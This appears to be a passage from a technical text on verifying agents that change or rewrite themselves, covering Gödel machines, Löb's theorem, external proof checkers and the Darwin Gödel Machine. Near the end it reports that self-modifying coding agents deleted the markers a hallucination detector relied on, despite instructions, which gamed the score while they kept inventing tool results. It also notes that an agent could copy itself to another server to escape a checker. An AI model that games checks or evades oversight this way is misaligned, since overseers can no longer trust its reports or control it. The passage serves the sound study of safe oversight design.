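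Suppose something blocks the path, and the robot's attempts to get round it keep ending at waypoint 3. When the log reaches a threshold number of failures, here four, the agent rewrites the description of `move(0, 1)` to match what it observed, giving more weight to recent attempts. The description now says that the action leads to waypoint 3. A planner then finds a sequence that achieves the original purpose, `move(0, 1), move(3, 1)`, which replaces the single action in the patrol plan.

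The team tested this with five waypoints and a varying number of spare routes. When each spare route had a 10% chance of being available, the agent found a patch in 3 runs out of 10. When the chance was 50% or higher, it found one in at least 9 out of 10.

In Gordon's terms, such a patch adds transitions, so the old properties are no longer guaranteed to hold. The route from 3 to 1 may cross an area that the robot must never enter. Stringer and colleagues point out that the patch may also have a side effect that prevents a later action in the same plan. The robot's programs are in Gwendolen, so AJPF could verify the patched plan, but AJPF is slow. Stringer and colleagues suggest running it when the robot is idle, but concede that this may not be feasible when a patch is urgent.

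They also consider verifying the plan in advance with a gap that any sequence up to a certain length could fill. This would cover every short patch, but it would greatly enlarge the search and force the programmer to handle outcomes that can never occur. *Adaptable Beliefs-Desires-Intentions Reasoning* (Stringer, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the work, proposes the more practical option of verifying a set of likely repairs beforehand and letting the agent choose only from those. The shop could, for example, verify one version of the agent for normal weeks and another for weeks when the approver is away.

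The thesis didn't verify any of the programs its agents learned. In its simulations, an average of 55% of agents still completed their missions after every action had begun to fail, but only 8% did so in a hallway with few alternative routes. Stringer also warns that some agents shouldn't try to learn from failure. If a drone's faulty rotor makes it lose an extra 10 metres on each manoeuvre, experimenting could crash it, so a controlled stop is safer.

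### Workflows that change during a run

Some frameworks for language-model agents let a running program add an agent to a team or change the rules for who acts next. Agentproof's earlier result doesn't cover the changed graph, so somebody has to verify the new one. The checker could run automatically after each change if it were connected to the frameworks, which Xavier and colleagues leave to future work. The structural checks are quick even on large graphs, so speed shouldn't be an obstacle. But the check should finish before the new graph takes effect, or the agent may take a faulty path before the check finds it.

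Verifying the new graph from its starting point isn't enough either, because some requests may be partway through the old one. Suppose the old workflow prepares a payment, asks the human and then pays, while the new one asks the human first, then prepares the payment and pays. Both satisfy P2. But if the switch happens while a request for 90 is at the preparation step, the human hasn't been asked yet and the new workflow has no approval step after preparation, so the agent pays without asking anybody. To prevent this, the shop can let open requests finish under the old workflow or send them back to the start of the new one.

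Sometimes the program changes and nobody updates the model. *Adaptive Model Checking* (Groce, Peled and Yannakakis, 2006) shows how to use the outdated model anyway. The authors' tool searches it for counterexamples and tries any it finds on the real system. The fault is real if the system reproduces the run; otherwise the model is wrong, and a learning algorithm uses that run to correct it.

If the search finds no counterexample, they warn, nothing follows about the real system. The tester then has to compare the model with the system by experiment, which takes a lot of work. The comparison needs an upper limit on the number of states in the real system. Each state the system may have beyond those in the model multiplies the work by the number of possible actions, so with ten actions, three extra states multiply it by 1,000. A shop whose supplier sends updates without a new model would do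 better to demand one than to attempt this comparison.

### Updated neural networks

Retraining a network usually shifts its weights without changing its structure, so parts of an old proof may still be useful. Recall the small network that turns a claim `x` between 0 and 100 into a refund `y`:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, x - 50)
y  = h1 - w × h2          (originally w = 1)
```

The shop proved that `y` never exceeds 50 by considering claims up to 50 and larger claims separately. If retraining changes `w` to 1.02, the same two cases still prove the property. If `w` becomes 0.98, a claim of 100 leads to a refund of 100 − 0.98 × 50 = 51, and the property fails. A 2% change in one weight is enough because the original network's largest refund was already 50.

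In both cases the tool can skip some work. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the old proof's tree of cases, adjusted according to which splits were useful, whereas an ordinary verifier starts with no splits. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) adds a shortcut for when only the last layer changes, as here, by keeping the results for the earlier layers and recomputing only the last one. How much work this saves depends on the size of the update. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) finds that after a small change the tool can often reuse the old result for a case, while a large change may leave little to reuse and even create extra work.

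One can also prepare for updates by verifying a range of weights. A wider range covers bigger updates but is harder to verify. For any `w` from 1 to 1.1, the refund on a large claim is at most `x − (x − 50) = 50`, so a single proof covers every retraining that keeps `w` in that range and changes nothing else. With a range from 0.9 to 1.1, the proof fails because `y` can reach 55.

These techniques have the same size limits as the network verifiers they build on, so they don't help with a retrained language model. In that case, the shop needs guard code with a proof that holds whatever the model outputs. *SEVerA* (Singh, 2026) builds such guards into agents that rewrite themselves. Each model call has a contract, and if the model's outputs don't meet it, the program uses a verified fallback.

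### How regulators treat learning in service

By the end of 2025, aviation regulators had largely avoided the problem by focusing on systems that stay fixed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's March 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train before approval and excludes learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's July 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and calls for a different approach to each.

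Since a 2022 change in the law, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve certain changes to a medical device in advance. Under its December 2024 guidance, the manufacturer of an AI device should submit a plan that describes the intended changes, sets out how each will be developed and tested, and assesses the risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan still needs one. The plan can include updates that the software makes automatically.

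The evidence in such a plan comes from tests on data, so it is weaker than a proof about all runs. But as with Stringer's pre-verified repairs and the range of weights above, someone decides beforehand which changes are acceptable, and any other change needs a new review. A shop could do the same by stating that the budget may vary between 0 and 1,000 and the model may change freely, but that any edit to lines 4 to 14 goes back to the verifier.

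### Deciding what to check

For each change, the shop can work through four options in order:

1. **No new check** if the change affects only things the proof already allows to vary, such as the model's output, or if it only removes actions. After a removal, somebody should still look for dead ends.
2. **A local check** if the change is confined to a few lines or one transition, adds no new tool, and the old invariant still applies. The verifier tests the changed part, and the shop confirms that the agent's current state satisfies the invariant.
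3. **A full check** if the change adds a tool, alters the order of steps or affects several agents at once. People should review the properties first, because the tool will happily prove one that no longer covers what matters.
4. **A halt** if nobody can say exactly what changed, if an assumption has turned out to be false, or if the required check fails or can't finish before the change takes effect.

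The agent needs a safe way to halt, which the shop should verify before activation. The refund agent can stop calling `pay` and reply "no" to every new request, which preserves all three properties. Freezing in the middle of a request would break P3. The halt procedure must also account for a payment already under way, since the bank may have sent the money before `spent` increased.

Here is how the rule applies to the refund agent:

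| Change | Decision |
|---|---|
| Retrain the model behind the guard code | No new proof of P1 or P2, but measure the error rate again |
| Remove the payment action | No new proof of P1 or P2, but look for dead ends |
| Raise the budget to 800 | Local check that the owner authorised it and that the new version keeps the old total |
| Ask again after a refusal | Full check, which shows that P3 fails unless the number of attempts is limited |
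| Add vouchers | Full check, after rewriting P1 to say how vouchers count |
| Load a plug-in that can change `spent` | Halt until the plug-in runs in a separate process |
| The new bank sometimes pays twice | Halt payments until the payment tool can detect duplicates |

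## When an agent must prove its own changes safe

So far, people have decided which changes to check, and a verifier outside the agent has checked them. An agent that writes its own new versions could also verify them, activating each one only after proving it acceptable. Each new version would then do the same for its successor.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the best-known design of this kind. The program has two parts. One deals with the outside world, for example by handling refunds. The other searches for a rewrite of the program, together with a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. Utility is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the program's lifetime. When the search succeeds, the program carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof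 search.

The proof must also show that switching now is better than keeping the current program and continuing to search, which might lead to a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, provided its axioms are consistent. In a relaxed version, the machine also accepts rewrites that are no worse than continuing to search.

The proof can draw on axioms about:

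- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
- the machine's own initial code
- the environment, including how inputs may depend on earlier outputs
- rewards and costs, including the time spent searching for proofs

The budget proof for the refund agent needed three short obligations about a few lines of code. A proof that a rewrite raises the shop's expected profit would also need axioms about how many customers send fake photographs and how many stop buying after a refusal.

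The machine can easily prove some rewrites worthwhile without calculating any utilities, such as one that doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to make. But for many other useful rewrites, it will never find a proof. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a particular rewrite is useful may be one of them.

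A proof may also exist but take too long to find. Schmidhuber's initial search tries all short proof-generating programs and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. With ten possible instructions, a 20-instruction program gets a share of about 1 in 10²⁰, so finding its proof takes roughly 10²⁰ times as many steps as running the program alone.

Whether a change helps an agent built on a language model mostly has to be learned from experience. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool, which may help a coding agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Programmers routinely adopt changes on the strength of tests, which a Gödel machine can't do. This counts against Schmidhuber's argument that humans can't do much either when no proof of usefulness exists.

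Higher utility also doesn't guarantee safety. If the utility function rewards fast refunds and doesn't include approval, the machine may be able to prove that deleting the approval step would increase utility.

### Löb's theorem

A harder problem arises when the new version also acts on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

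Let S be a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let `Prov(A)` mean "the statement A has a proof in S". Löb's theorem is:

```
If S proves  Prov(A) -> A,  then S proves A.
```

It seems harmless to say that a statement is true if it has a proof. But S can prove this about A only if it can also prove A itself. The theorem follows from another result of Gödel's, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

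1. Suppose S proves `Prov(A) -> A`.
2. Add "A is false" to S as an extra axiom, and call the result S⁺.
3. S⁺ proves that A has no proof in S, because such a proof would make A true.
4. If A has no proof in S, adding "A is false" can't cause a contradiction. S⁺ can follow this argument, so it proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's result, S⁺ must be inconsistent. "A is false" therefore contradicts S, which means that S proves A.

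### Why the agent can't approve its successor

Suppose version 1 of an agent takes an action only if it has a proof in S that the action is safe, and otherwise replies "no". It has written version 2, which finds proofs faster but follows the same rule. Activating version 2 is itself an action, so version 1 needs a proof in S that version 2 is safe. It might proceed as follows:

1. From the code of version 2, it proves that version 2 only ever replies "no" or takes actions that have a safety proof in S.
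2. It proves that replying "no" is safe.
3. For every other action, it needs the statement "if S proves this action safe, then it is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves that statement only for actions that S already proves safe.
5. Version 1 doesn't know which actions version 2 will choose, so it needs the statement for all of them, including emptying the shop's bank account. If S is sound, it has no proof that this is safe, so the argument fails at step 3.

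Version 2 may be safe, and anyone who trusts S can conclude this by reasoning outside S. Version 1 can't use that argument inside S, even to approve an exact copy of itself. It could approve a successor if it could predict every action the successor would take and prove each one safe, but it would gain little from such a successor. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an agent should be able to trust its future self to pursue its goals without predicting exactly what that self will do.

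In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) argue that the obstacle applies to Gödel machines. A Gödel machine can't prove that a successor using the same axioms is consistent. It also can't rule out its own inconsistency, and an inconsistent machine, which can prove anything, might happen to adopt the best possible policy. The Gödel machine therefore can't show that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on unchanged.

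Although this argument rules out the usual proof, a Gödel machine can still rewrite itself in some cases. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine would earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever forever, but its current program is still in a long set-up phase. A short proof can justify switching to a program that only presses the lever. The new program doesn't rely on proofs, so the switch doesn't require trusting its reasoning.

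### What happens if the agent trusts itself anyway

If a designer adds to S the axiom that everything the enlarged system proves is true, then by Löb's theorem the enlarged system proves every statement, including false ones.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a "procrastination paradox", which shows how such trust can go wrong even without a formal contradiction. An agent wants somebody to press a button eventually and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or leave the job to its next version, which has the same code. It reasons that the next version will either press the button or have proof that someone will press it later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

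A refund agent that reasoned this way could break P3, which requires an eventual reply to the customer, because each version could prove that a later one would reply and not send a reply itself.

### Ways round the obstacle

**Descending systems.** The simplest workaround is for each version to use a weaker proof system than the one before. Let T0 be standard set theory, and let each system T(n+1) be T(n) plus the axiom "whatever T(n) proves is true". An agent that starts with T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, but Fallenstein and Soares note that it can make only seven such rewrites. Starting with T(1,000,000) would allow one rewrite a day for over 2,700 years. In their model, however, even leaving the code unchanged counts as choosing a successor, so an agent that makes many decisions a second would soon run out of weaker systems.

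**Restricted properties.** They also describe an endless sequence of logically sound systems in which each one can rely on the next one's proofs, so an agent can rewrite itself any number of times. This works only for statements of the form "for every time t, a computer can check that nothing has gone wrong up to t". P1 has this form, but P3 has it only if the shop sets a deadline for each reply.

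**Assertibility.** Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, first considers letting the agent act on a proof that "A has a proof", as well as on a proof of A. This solves some cases, but the agent still can't act if it proves only "either A is true or A has a proof". Weaver then replaces "true" with a weaker notion, "assertible", which means roughly that somebody has a perfect justification for the statement. The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible without becoming inconsistent. However, it can't conclude that assertible statements are true, so the designers must decide that assertibility is enough to act on.

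**Probabilities.** *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties from one version to the next. With this approach, the shop would give up certainty about all runs. Probabilities also don't automatically prevent procrastination. Fallenstein and Soares report almost the same paradox in an earlier probabilistic system.

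Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. For one fixed limit, an agent could in principle examine every proof up to that length, but the number of proofs grows exponentially with the limit. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem that applies to a general argument covering all limits at once.

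*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can form statements about its own beliefs, and proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency.

### A fixed checker outside the agent

A shop can avoid most of this by taking the decision away from the agent. The shop keeps a small proof checker and a file of properties on a separate machine. The agent may write any new version, but only the checker can activate it, and only if it comes with a valid proof of P1 and P2.

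Löb's theorem doesn't block this proof, because the proof only has to show that a test guards every payment in the new version's code, not what the new version will later prove. The checker also reads the proof itself. Weaver notes that an agent can't act just because it learns that its assistant has proved something, but it can fetch the proof and check it line by line. People still have to trust the proof system, but they do so from outside it, as they already do with a proof assistant.

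Every version that passes has P1 and P2, and no version can activate the next, so both properties hold however many times the agent changes. The shop also has to carry the running total over correctly, as with the change of budget in the previous section. The design also allows a faster checker, because the agent can prove in S that the new checker accepts only statements that have proofs in S. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, since the claim is about which proofs exist, not whether their conclusions are true. Switching to a proof system more powerful than S requires a human decision.

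The checker controls only what passes through it. If the agent can start a copy of itself on another server, that copy can run without a proof. If the properties mention only payments, the agent can add vouchers without violating them. A proof of P1 and P2 also doesn't show that the new version is better than the old one.

Deciding whether a change is an improvement is much harder. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses a candidate whose behaviour depends on the decision. Suppose a new refund agent contains a copy of the shop's test and runs it on itself. The agent refuses every customer if the test accepts it, but would work better than the old version if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. The result also holds for tests that make random choices, if their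 error rate must stay below a fixed bound.

The paper recovers a guarantee by limiting the number of candidates and the time spent evaluating each one, so that a program can try them all. But the guarantee covers only the score from that limited evaluation. A checker of P1 and P2 doesn't need this guarantee, because rejecting some good versions is acceptable.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Recent self-improving systems mostly rely on tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues starts with one coding agent, built on a frozen language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round has four steps:

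1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive can be chosen.
2. The parent's test logs serve as the basis for a proposed new feature, which the parent then adds to its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

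Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained more precise editing tools and began to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed. Progress was also weaker without the archive, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

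The search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the gains carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one 59.5%. The overall gain is too large to be chance, but the tests are a poor measure of small changes, because one extra success on a set of 60 tasks raises the score by 1.7 points and the language model's answers vary from run to run. A single SWE-bench run of the system also took about two weeks.

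Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in a sandbox with time limits and recorded every change. The agents couldn't edit the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. This fixed outer loop resembles the shop's external checker, except that it relies on test scores.

In a separate experiment, the language model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never run. To detect this, the team had the agent's code add markers whenever it actually used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that the model was imitating one. One agent got a perfect score after only two changes in its line of descent by removing the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model still invented tool results, but the detector could no longer catch it. Another agent reached 1.67 out of 2 without cheating.

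The team had hidden the detector from the agents during self-modification, and found that cheating was more common when the agents could see it. But the detector still depended on markers produced by code that the agents could edit. A formal property about the markers would have had the same weakness, much as P1 still holds when someone deletes the line that updates `spent`. The code that records tool use, like the code that counts money paid, has to sit outside the part the agent can change.

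### Successors and formal checks

Later systems score higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 56.7% and 78.3% on a 60-task selection from SWE-bench, and 93.3% on Polyglot. The systems use different language models, so these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from better self-improvement.

They also differ in what the agent can change and when. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works on a task, so there is no natural pause for a check. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This may lead to better agents, but a safety check is of little use if the agent can rewrite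 it. AIDE², another recent system, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, which makes it harder for the agent to tailor its changes to the test.

Even a test that hasn't been gamed sometimes accepts an unsafe change, and the risk grows with the number of changes. If a test wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe changes and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 is 63%. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore requires the error rates to add up to a finite total over an endless series of changes, while the system still accepts infinitely many improvements. A test can meet the first condition by becoming steadily stricter, but it may then reject nearly every change. A sound proof checker never accepts a change that violates the property it checks, as long as its trusted base is correct.

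*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that limits the total risk of error over a whole run. With a limit of 5%, for example, the system could allow 2.5% for the first decision, 1.25% for the second, and so on. It accepts a change only if the statistical evidence is strong enough for that change's share of the risk, and it keeps the search for changes separate from the test that confirms them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker than a proof, and they evaluated the method only in numerical and synthetic experiments.

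Few of the new systems use formal verification, though SEVerA, from the previous section, does. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a runtime called Antaḥkaraṇa, with a machine-checked proof that its self-governing loop can't bypass its controls. Its developers also check at later releases whether the original safety invariants still hold unchanged. The proof covers a model of the control mechanism, not the running code, and it doesn't show that any particular change is an improvement.
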